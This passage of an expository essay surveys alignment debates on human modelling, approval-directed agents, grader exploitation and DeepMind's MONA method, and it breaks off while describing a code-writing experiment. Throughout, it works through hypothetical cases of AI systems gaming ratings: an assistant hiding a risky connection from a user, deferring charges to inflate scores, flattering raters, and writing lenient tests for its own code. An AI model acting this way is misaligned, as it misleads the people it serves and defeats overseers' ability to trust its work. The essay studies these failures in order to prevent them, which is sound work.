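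The argument assumes that knowledge of people makes flawed designs more likely to pass. Kumar and Garrabrant compare using this knowledge to studying past exam papers, which can raise a student's mark without improving their grasp of the subject. They accept that a system with no model of humans can also fool its auditors, because each time engineers reject a design and adjust the system, they favour versions whose faults they can't see. But engineers make these adjustments far less often than a training process adjusts a model, so Kumar and Garrabrant expect the effect to be weaker.

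The programming run by Wen and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish the two cases. Its reward used no human ratings, but the researchers chose it to imitate how evaluators check code. They therefore built a simple model of a human evaluator into the training, even though nobody asked the system to predict a person's judgments.

A second argument is that a bug's worst outcomes are worse if the system knows about people. If developers make a mistake in a system, its behaviour will depend on its knowledge in ways they didn't intend. Suppose a programming error reverses the sign of the objective. A puzzle-solving system would then fail at puzzles, while a system with an accurate model of human preferences would pursue what people most dislike. A system that understands what people overlook could also use that knowledge to hide its activities. And if it aims to satisfy human values,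 outsiders could threaten those values to control it.

Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative risks. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer. Because people pursue goals, predicting them might also produce a component inside the system that pursues its own goals, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this risk only slightly.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard the case against human models as decisive. A transport network, for example, is for people, so it is difficult even to specify the task without modelling them. Written objectives also tend to leave out things people care about, and systems without human models may perform worse. Kumar and Garrabrant mainly want more practical research on such systems, because in their view most engineering work on safety takes human modelling for granted.

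### Replies to the case

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replies that avoiding human models would rule out human oversight of an agent's reasoning. If people rate an agent's reasoning as well as its answers, the agent will learn about them from the ratings. Shah thinks this kind of oversight could make agents much safer. A developer who gave it up to prevent manipulation might get an agent that reasons badly in ways no one notices.

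Shah also thinks the task matters more than the source of the feedback. A system that designs advertising has to understand people however developers train it, whereas a system that predicts protein shapes needs to know little about them. He agrees that developers should favour tasks such as physics and engineering over sales and marketing. He and Garrabrant disagree mainly about whether any realistic route to safe AI can work with very little human modelling. Shah doubts it, but Garrabrant thinks it is likely enough to deserve more research than it gets.

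Another objection is that the essay asserts, but doesn't show, that modelling people is close to manipulating them "in design space", meaning that a small change to a system could turn one into the other. One critic gives the example of a police data scientist who wants to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The critic argues that nobody would stop this project on the grounds that such a program is close to one that plans the perfect crime.

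Garrabrant has since clarified that he means people inspecting a system would struggle to tell the two activities apart. He thinks that with enough research they might learn to distinguish a system modeling physics from one modeling people, but he sees no hope of telling whether a system models people to help them or to manipulate them. This answers the police example, because the purpose of a table of predicted crime clearances is obvious. But his claim is a forecast about inspection methods, and he offers no experiment to support it.

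Developers who build agents on language models have already given up much of the choice over whether those agents model people. Kumar and Garrabrant note that a system trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop human models than one trained in an artificial world. An agent built on a language model has therefore learned a great deal about people before anyone rates its plans. It would keep that knowledge if the ratings were removed, though it would have one less reason to use it.

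### Yudkowsky's doubt

Christiano is more hopeful about agents that predict people. In another Arbital essay, he argues that they can work despite large errors in their models of humans. Even a very poor model would predict that people don't approve of being killed. A somewhat better one would predict that they want the agent to ask when it is unsure and not to manipulate them. An agent that behaves this way gives its user chances to correct its other mistakes. Christiano compares the right behaviour to the centre of a huge crater, since an agent that lands anywhere inside will eventually reach the middle.

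Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, doubts that a predictor would generalise so safely. As Christiano summarises the objection, the predictor might learn that people approve of actions that maximise expected utility, but define "utility" using values that differ from theirs. This rule could fit all the ratings so far. In a new situation, the action with the highest utility under that definition might kill the user, and the predictor would still predict approval for it.

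Christiano answers that this would be a bad prediction. The user wouldn't approve, and any person could see that. He thinks the question is how hard it is for a machine to detect that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He concedes that this may look easy to us partly because we are people predicting people, but he still expects a capable predictor to get such cases right. The language models that Dragan describes support him, since they can infer that people value a house of cards. But they don't show whether a reward model fitted to ratings would use that information.

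In a comment on the essay, Ryan Carey points out that the answer depends on how the agent uses its predictions. Suppose the predictor is badly wrong about one action in a million and gives each of those the highest possible rating. An agent that picks at random from the actions a person might take has a one-in-a-million chance of picking a misjudged one. An agent that searches ten million actions for the highest predicted rating will find and choose a misjudged one more than 99.99% of the time.

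Carey mentions quantilising as an intermediate approach, in which the agent picks at random from the best-rated share of human-like actions. If it picks from the top 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely, so if one in a million human-like actions is misjudged, the agent's chance of picking a misjudged action is at most one in 10,000. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose. Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing for agents that stay close to what people would do than for agents that search widely for the most approved action, as in his original definition of approval direction.

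### Recovering what the rater wants from mistaken ratings

Some researchers model the rater on purpose, to correct for the rater's mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle it seemed to be holding it. Ordinary training credits those ratings to putting the hand in front of the ball. A learner with a model of the raters' beliefs could credit them to grasping, which is what the raters wanted.

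Lang and Forré describe each piece of behaviour by its features, the things about it that matter to the rater. The rater assigns a value to each feature, and the values add up:

rating = sum of (strength the rater believes each feature has × its value)

true worth = sum of (strength each feature actually has × its value)

The learner uses the first equation to work out the values and then puts them into the second. In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories, and the features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons:

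| Story | Features and strengths | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule-breaking 1, moral lessons 1 | −3 |
| 2 | Non-linear storytelling 1, moral lessons 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Scariness 1, moral lessons 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Non-linear storytelling 3, moral lessons 2 | 4 |

The only values that fit are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Four ratings are enough to predict how much Alice would like any other story with these features. With prior information that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, the learner wouldn't need the third story.

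The method becomes more useful when the rater misses something. Suppose a programmer rates code, and other examples have established that valid code is worth 5 points. The code in block A contains a security flaw that the programmer doesn't notice, and block B contains one that they do:

| | What the programmer believes | What is true | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | Valid | Valid, with a security flaw | 5 |
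| Block B | Valid, with a security flaw | Valid, with a security flaw | −3 |

A learner that ignores the programmer's beliefs sees two identical descriptions with different ratings. The best it can do is give both the average score, 1, which treats flawed code as slightly better than nothing. A learner that knows what the programmer noticed can work out from block B that a security flaw is worth −8, so it scores both blocks at −3 and disregards the mistaken rating of block A.

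Without block B, the belief model can't help, because the programmer's ratings would contain no information about how they value security flaws. A value of +8 would fit the ratings as well as −8. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings leave no such ambiguity about the worth of any possible behaviour. Raters generally have to notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes, and in enough different combinations to separate its effect from the others.

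In Maria's case, the method could in principle go further than careful ratings. If her assistant knows about the engineering work and knows that she doesn't, it can treat her 0.8 as evidence that she values a cheap journey that gets her there on time. It can then work out that this journey is worth 0.1 to her, although she never rated it 0.1. Ordinary RLHF would instead reward work that looks better than it is, the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues described.

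### What a belief model requires

The calculation assumes that the learner knows which features the rater cares about, how strongly each is present, and how strongly the rater believes it is. It also assumes that values add up and the rater can state an exact score. Nobody has all this information about a real rater. Lang and Forré therefore prove that a learner can use a broader model, as long as that model is complete and can express every combination of values and ratings that the true model can. The learner doesn't have to know which of its concepts correspond to the rater's.

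They suggest that a large language model could supply the concepts, since researchers have found that many human ideas correspond to simple directions in such a model's internal activity. A developer would also need a version of the model that overlooks what the rater overlooks. Lang and Forré propose several ways to get one:

- If the rater's only problem is missing information, give the model the same partial record that the rater saw.
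- Instruct the model to think about the record as a typical human evaluator would, or train it to do so.
- Use an earlier and less capable version of the model, in the hope that its blind spots match the rater's.

The developer would fit the ratings to this limited version's internal activity and then apply the fitted values to the full version, which sees everything. Lang and Forré present the proposal as preliminary and haven't tested it. They call the imitation of the rater's beliefs its most speculative part. A model told to think like a person may change its answers without changing its internal activity, and a weaker model may miss different things from a hurried human. Their guarantee also doesn't fully extend to comparisons, which most RLHF relies on. They leave the case where the belief model is only approximately right to later work.

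### When the model of the rater is wrong

A wrong model of a person can be worse than a vague one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys peanuts in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly evaluate the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes they compared both concludes that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst option available and learns the opposite of what they want. Maria's assistant could make a similar error if it offered her five journeys and she read only the first two.

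*Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan, compares the harm from people's biases with the harm from misunderstanding those biases. In simulations, a learner that knew which bias a person had could infer their preferences fairly well, and some biases even helped. Wrongly assuming the person was nearly rational did much more harm than which bias the person had. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a better one further away. The learner assumed they had seen both and concluded that the distant reward was not much better.

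*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate the human model has to be. It first proves that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the squared distance between the inferred and true values more than half its maximum. The proof constructs such a case by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which real biases are unlikely to do.

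They then prove a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour responds smoothly to their values:

expected squared error in values ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The human model's error is the average KL divergence between the person's real and predicted behaviour. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour depends on values. If c is 2 and the model's error is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.1, and halving the model's error halves this limit. If c is 0.1 and the model's error is unchanged, the limit is 2, so the guarantee is weak when behaviour reveals little about values. The condition roughly requires that once chocolate is rewarding enough for someone to choose it over vanilla, increasing its reward further never makes them switch back. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition.

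The researchers tested the relationship in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Simulated players underestimated the role of chance, overvalued immediate rewards or were still learning the game. They also collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to how these people really played, the learner located the landing pad more accurately. Small errors in the human model never led to very large errors in the result.

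The tests are reassuring about simple cases. In each one, the learner had to infer only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and it watched people act instead of reading their ratings of plans. A model of Maria would have to cover many values and many kinds of oversight. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the encouraging result when its condition doesn't hold could get very bad values without knowing it.

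A learner can protect itself against some errors by staying uncertain about what the person wants. Dragan recommends this for accidental patterns in the data. If raters have liked answers with a few emojis, for example, the learner should remain unsure whether they like the emojis or something else about those answers. But she says staying uncertain doesn't help when the feedback is systematically biased. A learner that treats Maria's 10 approvals of tight connections as honest evidence will become more confident with each one.

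To correct such a bias, a developer needs to know what the rater overlooks. Planted flaws, which can reveal when a rater is tired, could also reveal this. If Maria approves 9 out of 10 plans with a planted tight connection, the developer can build that rate into the model of her. But developers can plant only flaws they understand, so they would have to guess which flaws the rater is missing in plans too complex for anyone to check.

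## Whether an agent should aim at the rating

An agent that searches hard for highly rated plans may discover which flaws a rater misses before its developers do. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this is a reason never to build an agent whose goal is a high rating. His essay, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, is on his website, TurnTrout.

Turner calls any procedure that scores plans a grader. It can be a person or a reward model, and it can also be hypothetical. An agent could aim at the score Albert Einstein would give a plan after some thought, just as Christiano's Arthur aims at the rating Hugh would give after a few hours. So the argument doesn't depend on the agent tampering with a real grader. It has four premises:

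1. An agent whose goal is a high rating gains from any plan that the grader overrates, so it has a reason to look for such plans.
2. The space of possible plans is so vast that it contains plans that would fool the grader, and a capable agent will find them.
3. The agent is therefore safe only if the grader withstands every plan the agent can come up with.
4. No human can do that, and neither can a program that imitates human judgement.

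Even a simple agent that can take any of ten actions at each step has 10²⁰ possible plans of 20 steps. Checking a billion of them a second would take about 3,000 years.

As with the 100 journeys that one person rated once each, the top-rated plan is often one rated too high by chance. This effect, known as the optimiser's curse, grows with the number of plans. Suppose ordinary plans are all worth 0.4, the grader's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one excellent plan is correctly rated 0.8. The highest rating among three ordinary plans is about 0.48 on average, so the excellent plan wins easily. The average rises to about 0.65 with 100 ordinary plans and about 0.89 with a million, at which point the agent chooses an ordinary plan. An agent that knows how the grader works can end up choosing an overrated plan after considering far fewer, because it can look for the grader's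 errors directly.

Turner personally estimates about a 95% chance that developers won't train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent. He accepts that an agent would have nothing to exploit in a grader that gives 1 to a single plan written out in advance and 0 to everything else. His claim concerns plans that people couldn't have specified themselves, which are the ones they would want a capable agent for.

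### The rating as training signal and as goal

Turner doesn't object to using ratings in training. When raters reward a simulated robot for a backflip, training strengthens whatever computation produced the backflip. The trained robot may then do backflips without predicting anyone's rating or aiming for a high one.

An agent's goal, in this sense, is what its choices depend on. Suppose Maria's assistant has always booked punctual trains and received good ratings, and she then decides she prefers to fly. An assistant that aims at her rating will switch to flights as soon as it learns this, while one that values punctual trains will keep booking them until further training changes it. While Maria preferred trains, nobody could have told the two apart by their bookings.

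Christiano's approval-directed agent chooses every action by its predicted rating, so Turner counts it among the designs his argument rules out. He makes an allowance for agents with few possible actions, since a rater can judge every option if the agent has only ten buttons to press. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find and use actions that fool the rater. There are 10⁶⁰⁰ possible 200-word texts with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, though nearly all are nonsense.

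Christiano's essay on Arbital reassures readers that if Arthur turns out smarter than Hugh expects, the only problem is that Arthur can't use all of his intelligence to devise excellent plans. Turner instead thinks Arthur would use the extra intelligence to find actions that Hugh overrates.

### Two children

Turner and Garrett Baker introduced the argument in an earlier essay on TurnTrout, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, with a story about a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which produces what Turner calls a "value-child", or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which produces an "evaluation-child".

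At first both boys study. Evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and he then notices that plans involving the gym teacher score slightly higher, because his mother has a crush on the teacher. He spends less time on his work and more time near the teacher. As he gets much smarter, he finds stranger errors in the model. Perhaps if he writes certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head to the left, the model returns ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He has no reason to ignore this, because his mother taught him to care only about a high score.

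Value-child has no use for the symbols because they wouldn't help him work hard. On value-child's first day, as Turner describes it, his friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream in the maths lesson and learn less, so he asks a classmate about a homework problem and walks away. Like any planner, he compares and judges plans, but he chooses this one because he expects it to lead him to do more work, not because he is trying to find a plan he will rate highly.

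Value-child can still be fooled. One reader suggested that he might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but he thought value-child would make such errors by accident, whereas evaluation-child looks for them.

Turner and Baker also consider several ways to make the grader work. One is to make it smarter as the agent gets smarter, on the theory that judging a plan is easier than devising one. They reply that this advantage disappears when the agent knows how the grader works and designs a plan to exploit it. They are also doubtful about quantilising, the compromise Carey mentioned, because someone would first have to find a collection of plans whose best-rated share is mostly good.

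They conclude that the difficulty comes from making the rating the goal, not from the complexity of human values, because it doesn't depend on how complicated the goal is. A grader for planting flowers or moving one strawberry would also have to withstand every plan a superintelligent agent could devise.

### How the mother would do it

Rohin Shah, who also replied to Kumar and Garrabrant, accepts that an agent aiming at ratings will exploit its grader's errors if it can. He asks how the mother would produce value-child. She might instead end up with a boy who values challenging work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

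Suppose developers are training an agent to value diamonds, and they reward it whenever it seems to have made some. If it once puts a picture of diamonds in front of the camera and they reward it by mistake, they strengthen a tendency to make pictures. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the world with clear quartz. In both cases the developers don't get the diamonds they wanted, even though the agent isn't trying to fool a grader.

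Shah therefore thinks developers have to compare the risk that an agent aiming at ratings may trick its grader with the risk that an agent with its own values may have the wrong ones. Turner's argument describes only the first risk, so even if all its premises are true, it doesn't show which design is safer.

A defender of Turner's position answered that the rating design works only if developers get the agent to aim at the grader's ratings and the grader is impossible to exploit. The other design only requires developers to give the agent the right value. If each of these three conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met, the rating design would work 25% of the time and the other design would work 50% of the time.

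Shah replies that the two successes aren't independent. To instil the right value, developers have to reward the right behaviour, which requires judging the agent's plans accurately. If they can do that, they already have most of what a good grader needs. In the extreme case, where both successes depend entirely on accurate judgement, both designs work 50% of the time. Shah calls this argument loose. He allows that an 80% solution to the problem of judging plans might be enough to instil a value, while a grader that the agent is trying to exploit might need a solution better than 99%.

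This last possibility matters a great deal for Turner's case. In a third essay on TurnTrout, he argues for it by saying that values don't have to be exact. A person's fondness for sweets may consist of thousands of small habits, such as reaching for a sweet when they see one, and the person would still like sweets if many of those habits disappeared. Two students can both do well at school even if one cares a little more about grades and the other about learning. A grader does have to be exact, because one badly overrated plan is enough to make it fail if the agent is searching for such a plan.

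Shah agrees that an agent's values needn't be perfect. He worries about extra, unwanted values, such as the tendency to make pictures, because a capable agent will pursue a wrong value as effectively as a right one. He also disputes that a grader must withstand every conceivable plan, arguing that it can make mistakes as long as the agent can't find and exploit them.

At one point Turner summed up how difficult he thought each of them found the two designs. Shah's column is therefore Turner's guess.

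| Task | Turner | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Give an agent the rating as its goal | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Give an agent a value of its own | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Choose a rating goal that leads to good results | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Choose a value that leads to good results | Hard | Hard |

Shah also sees an advantage in ratings. Developers have to be sure that they want diamonds and not sapphires before they train an agent to value diamonds, but a rater who doesn't know what they want can give the highest rating to a plan that helps them find out. If Maria isn't sure whether to go to the wedding, an assistant that aims at her considered rating can help her think it over, whereas one that values punctual trains will book one before she has decided.

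In practice the two men are closer than this suggests. Shah expects most systems built in the near to medium term to have goals of their own, even if raters get elaborate help during training. He wants good graders mainly to supervise training, and Turner doesn't oppose that. Shah has since co-written a paper on MONA, a method that trains agents on approval. His co-author David Lindner told Filan (2025) that MONA's basic aim is to prevent bad behaviour in AI systems.

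### Comparing a few plans

Another reply to Turner's premises is that no realistic agent looks through a vast space of plans. Turner uses this point himself to argue for agents with values. He says he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions. His errors in judging three plans are small, and he doesn't expect them to be fatal.

Shah answers that this only moves the question to how the three plans were chosen. They are good only because habits, memory or training ruled out countless worse ones before anyone compared them. If that filtering favoured plans that look good over plans that are good, comparing only three won't help.

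Turner's sketch of a diamond-making agent's program shows why this is hard to settle. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. It generates five changes to the plan, adopts one that it predicts will produce more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. It considers at most five options at a time, but over 1,000 rounds it could consider up to 5,000, each based on the best plan so far. Shah said the loop looked like a search for whatever the agent's diamond-judging component scores highest, which is what Turner wants to avoid. Turner disagrees because the part that proposes changes has learned to propose ways of making diamonds, whereas in an agent that aims at ratings it would have learned to propose ways of getting a high score.

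Even people, who consider few plans, fall for bad ideas. One critic points to cults and crazy ideologies, some of which came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to do as much thinking as that society does, which would give it as many chances to talk itself into something terrible. Turner replies that most such cases involve other people, who shape ideas to win converts. That explains why people join a cult better than it explains why a founder believes his own doctrine.

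### Whether the agent would guard its own judgement

Turner's main reason for trusting value-child is that a reflective agent, one that can predict the effects of its own thinking, will try not to fool itself. A diamond-making agent can foresee that some lines of thought, such as simulating a manipulative superintelligence, would leave it with a bad plan and few diamonds, so it thinks about better ways to make diamonds instead. An agent that aims at ratings has no such reason to avoid these thoughts, because a plan that fools the grader would achieve its aim.

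Shah questions whether the two agents differ in this respect. Turner gives the example of Bill, who wants only to believe that he owns diamonds and studies psychology to delude himself better. Turner presents Bill as working against his own judgement. Shah considers Bill's goal coherent, since Bill looks self-defeating only to someone who thinks he ought to want diamonds. Shah also says that Bill would protect this goal. Before putting electrodes in his brain, for instance, Bill might study consciousness to make sure that he would still be the one enjoying the belief.

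The diamond-making agent has to guard its judgement too. Suppose it finds a process that uses slightly less energy but leaves impurities in the stones. It runs so many factories that a saving of 0.001% is worth having, so it has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency keeps producing borderline cases like this. Turner's defender expects it to be careful about them because it wants diamonds. Shah thinks an agent that aimed at ratings and could reflect on its grader would be similarly careful.

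Another critic's answer seems more important. The agent uses its own understanding of diamonds to decide what counts as being fooled, and that understanding may differ from its programmer's. If it has learned to value transparent rocks, it will count a world full of quartz as a success, and careful reflection will only help it produce more quartz. Reflection preserves the values an agent already has, so it can protect value-child from the blackboard symbols but can't correct a slight difference between his idea of hard work and his mother's.

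### An agent that approves of its own steps

Christiano anticipated part of Turner's objection in 2014. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and he might pursue good predictions, or high ratings, as a goal in his own thinking. Christiano's solution is to choose the steps in Arthur's thinking by approval too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to perform it highly, not because it will lead to a high rating later.

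Suppose Maria's assistant has noticed that she skims. It could put the seven-minute connection at the bottom of the page, where she is unlikely to read it. An assistant that maximises her rating for the finished plan will do this, since she will rate the plan higher if she misses the connection. An internally approval-directed assistant first has to predict how she would rate the step "look for a place where Maria won't notice the connection". She would rate it very badly, so the assistant never takes it. According to the Arbital essay, such an agent "wouldn't try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings", because doing so would win approval for reasons that Hugh doesn't approve of.

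This contradicts Turner's first premise, since the agent has no reason to look for overrated plans even though ratings guide everything it does. But Hugh must be able to recognise a bad step when he considers it. He would easily reject "find a place she won't notice", but he might approve "move the connection details to the appendix for clarity". A long series of innocent-looking steps could still end in a misleading plan. Christiano assumes that Hugh is coherent, so that steps he approves of add up to behaviour he approves of. The experiments on tired and hurried raters give little reason to expect such coherence from real people.

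The idea also can't apply to every operation. A computer has to move data between registers to work out whether Hugh would approve of anything, and it can't seek his approval for each move. Christiano accepts that at some level the agent just follows its program or a learned rule of thumb. He says the same is true of goal-directed agents, whose lowest-level operations don't involve thinking about the goal.

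Nobody in this debate describes a way to train such an agent and confirm that it works as intended. Christiano thought the most important question for further research was probably whether an intelligent approval-directed agent could be built without goal-directed behaviour inside it, and he guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. He was pessimistic about searching through possible agents and keeping those whose behaviour scores well. The developer has no control over how such an agent works inside, and an agent that earns high approval in every test may not earn it elsewhere. Similarly, people don't reliably maximise the number of their descendants, although evolution selected their ancestors for having them.

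RLHF on finished answers resembles that search, because the ratings don't assess the computation that produced each answer. Developers can also have people or models rate the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. That brings training closer to Christiano's idea, but nobody rates the network's internal activity that produces each written step.

### Looking for the difference in trained models

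Turner and Shah agree that an agent aiming at ratings would exploit a weak grader. They disagree about whether developers can give an agent a good value using judgements that wouldn't be good enough for a grader. Turner's argument depends on this being possible, but his four premises don't include it. If it is possible, Turner's design is safer. If instilling a value takes judgement almost as reliable as grading does, his argument shows how hard the problem is without favouring either design.

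The debate has rested on thought experiments, though researchers can observe one of the points in dispute, namely whether training on approval produces agents that aim at approval. Turner thinks the following story, in which it doesn't, is plausible. Early in training, ratings mostly reward honest and helpful behaviour, so the agent comes to value honesty. Later it realises that deceiving its raters would earn more reward. By then it doesn't want to deceive anyone, so it never tries, and training never rewards deception.

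The story assumes that the agent won't hit on deception by accident. Suppose it tries a random action 1% of the time, has ten actions to choose from, and would need to take five particular actions in a row that it would otherwise never take. The chance of this on any one attempt is (0.01 × 0.1)⁵, or one in 10¹⁵. But a language model can mislead in a single confident sentence, and it has read many such sentences before anyone rates it. The person who wrote the story also doubted this assumption, because training on complicated tasks should reward trying new things in case they are good, and that habit would lead the agent towards manipulation.

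The experiments by Wang and colleagues in 2026 count against the story as it applies to simple errors, since no early preference for honesty stopped their policies from learning to invent the confident details that the reward model scored highly. But these policies were trained on a narrow reward and could not foresee what training would do to them, so a more reflective agent might behave differently.

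The results also don't show that the policies were aiming at the score. A model that has come to prefer confident detail would make up the same things as a model that predicts what its grader likes and provides it. Shah's mistaken diamond-maker and Turner's evaluation-child can behave identically as long as the grader stays the same. GPT-4o's sycophancy is ambiguous in the same way, since a model may flatter people to get a thumbs-up or out of a habit formed in training.

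To distinguish the two, a researcher has to change what the grader rewards without training the agent further. A simpler case is a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. If someone then moves the coin and the agent still runs to the right, it has learned to reach the end of the level rather than to collect coins. For Maria's assistant, the researcher could run 200 trials in which Maria asks for a reliable journey. In 100 of them, the background material would mention that an automatic scorer will look only at the price, and in the other 100 it would leave the scorer out.

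If the assistant books the cheapest unreliable journey 10 times without the information and 40 times with it, the difference is too large to be chance, and its choices evidently depend on what it believes about the scorer. If it books such journeys 10 times in both cases, it may just prefer cheap tickets, which would still be a fault in its training. The researcher would have to word the background material carefully, because an assistant that took the remark about price as an instruction would also book more cheap journeys, but to follow the instruction rather than to raise its score.

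## Rating plans before or after the results are known

How much an agent gains from its rater's mistakes depends partly on when the rater gives the rating. Raters give foresight ratings before anyone knows the results of an action, and hindsight ratings afterwards.

Maria's considered rating of 0.4 for the train journey was a foresight rating, made before the result was known. In hindsight, after missing the ceremony, she would rate it about 0.1, which is what it was really worth.

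But an agent can influence how its results look. Suppose Maria rates each trip after checking that month's card statement, and her assistant can defer a charge until the following month. It could book first class, defer the charge and earn an excellent rating for a trip that seems to have cost nothing. A hindsight rating rewards results that look good, even if the agent arranged for them to look that way. A foresight rating rewards a step only if the rater expects it to help, and Maria would see no reason to defer the charge if the assistant asked her in advance.

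### Hacks that take several steps

*MONA* defines single-step reward hacking as one undesired action that earns a high reward. Sycophancy is an example, because a flattering answer can win approval by itself. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward only by combining at least two steps.

Maria's assistant first chooses how to pay, then books a ticket. The table shows how she would rate the trip after seeing her statement.

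| | Standard ticket | First-class ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Defer the charge | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A first-class trip is really worth 0.3 to her, no matter when she pays for it. The assistant gets the 0.9 only by combining the deferred charge with the expensive ticket.

Reward hacks that take several steps can be much harder to detect than single bad actions. Early steps can undermine the checks on later ones, and a long series of steps can take the agent into situations that no person understands. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice bad behaviour, which doesn't work for hacks they fail to detect.

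### Three objectives

Google DeepMind published MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) in January 2025. It is designed to prevent multi-step hacks even when raters can't recognise them. Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because the agent learns to maximise only the reward for its next step, while the rater considers that step's long-term effects.

The method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in what the agent's action at step t should maximise. Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in situation s:

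- Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]
- Short-sighted objective: r(sₜ, aₜ)
- MONA: r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ)

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The approval A is the rater's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The rater has to make this estimate without seeing the action's results.

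Choosing how to pay earns Maria's assistant no immediate reward. Suppose that, asked in advance, she would give paying now an approval of 0.7 and deferring the charge 0.5. With γ at 1, the three objectives give these values for the first step:

| Objective | Pay now | Defer the charge | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | Defers the charge and books first class |
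| Short-sighted | 0 | 0 | Pays either way, by chance |
| MONA | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | Pays now and books a standard ticket |

Maria only has to like the step slightly less than the alternative, even if she hasn't worked out what the assistant could do with a deferred charge.

Her approval wouldn't have this effect if the developer added it to ordinary reinforcement learning. Deferring the charge would then earn 1.4 (0.5 + 0.9), and paying now would earn 1.3 (0.7 + 0.6). David Lindner, one of MONA's creators, told Filan that people now typically use "process supervision" to mean rewarding individual steps while still training the agent to maximise the sum.

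MONA protects only the first step in this example. If the assistant deferred the charge for some other reason, then at the second step booking first class would earn 0.9 and booking a standard ticket 0.7, so training would still favour first class.

### What each agent has an incentive to control

The *MONA* paper proves a theorem about this difference, in which an agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by setting that thing directly. When an ordinary reinforcement learner chooses an action, it has an incentive to control every situation and reward that follows. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

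The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it affects. The agent has an incentive to control a variable X exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action through X to a reward that counts in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the next situation, which affects the one after that, and so on to the final reward. Every reward along the way counts, so the agent has an incentive to control everything on the path. In MONA, later rewards don't count towards the current choice and no path leads from them to a reward that counts, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

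Maria's assistant therefore has an incentive to control next week's card statement under ordinary training but not under MONA. Under both, it has an incentive to control her opinion of the step she is rating now, for example by claiming that deferred payment protects her from fraud. The proof also requires that approval not depend on later events. If Maria waited for the statement before rating the method of payment, an arrow would run from the statement to her approval, and the assistant would again have an incentive to control the statement.

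The theorem describes incentives and doesn't guarantee behaviour. An agent may find a hack by accident, or training may give it a habit of hacking that no reward directly encouraged. In an appendix, the researchers show that looking further ahead can even lead an agent to get less reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that considers one step takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that considers two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. The one-step agent did better by luck, and could do worse in other cases. The researchers argue that an agent that finds a hack by accident is much less dangerous than one that searches for hacks.

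### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash helped set the standard for judging its own work by writing tests for its programs. It received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program to solve the problem. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

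A second copy of the model graded the tests. Each test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and nothing otherwise. The instructions to the grader didn't mention coverage, so a set of tests could score well without checking the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The reward for the tests counted one tenth as much as the reward for the program.

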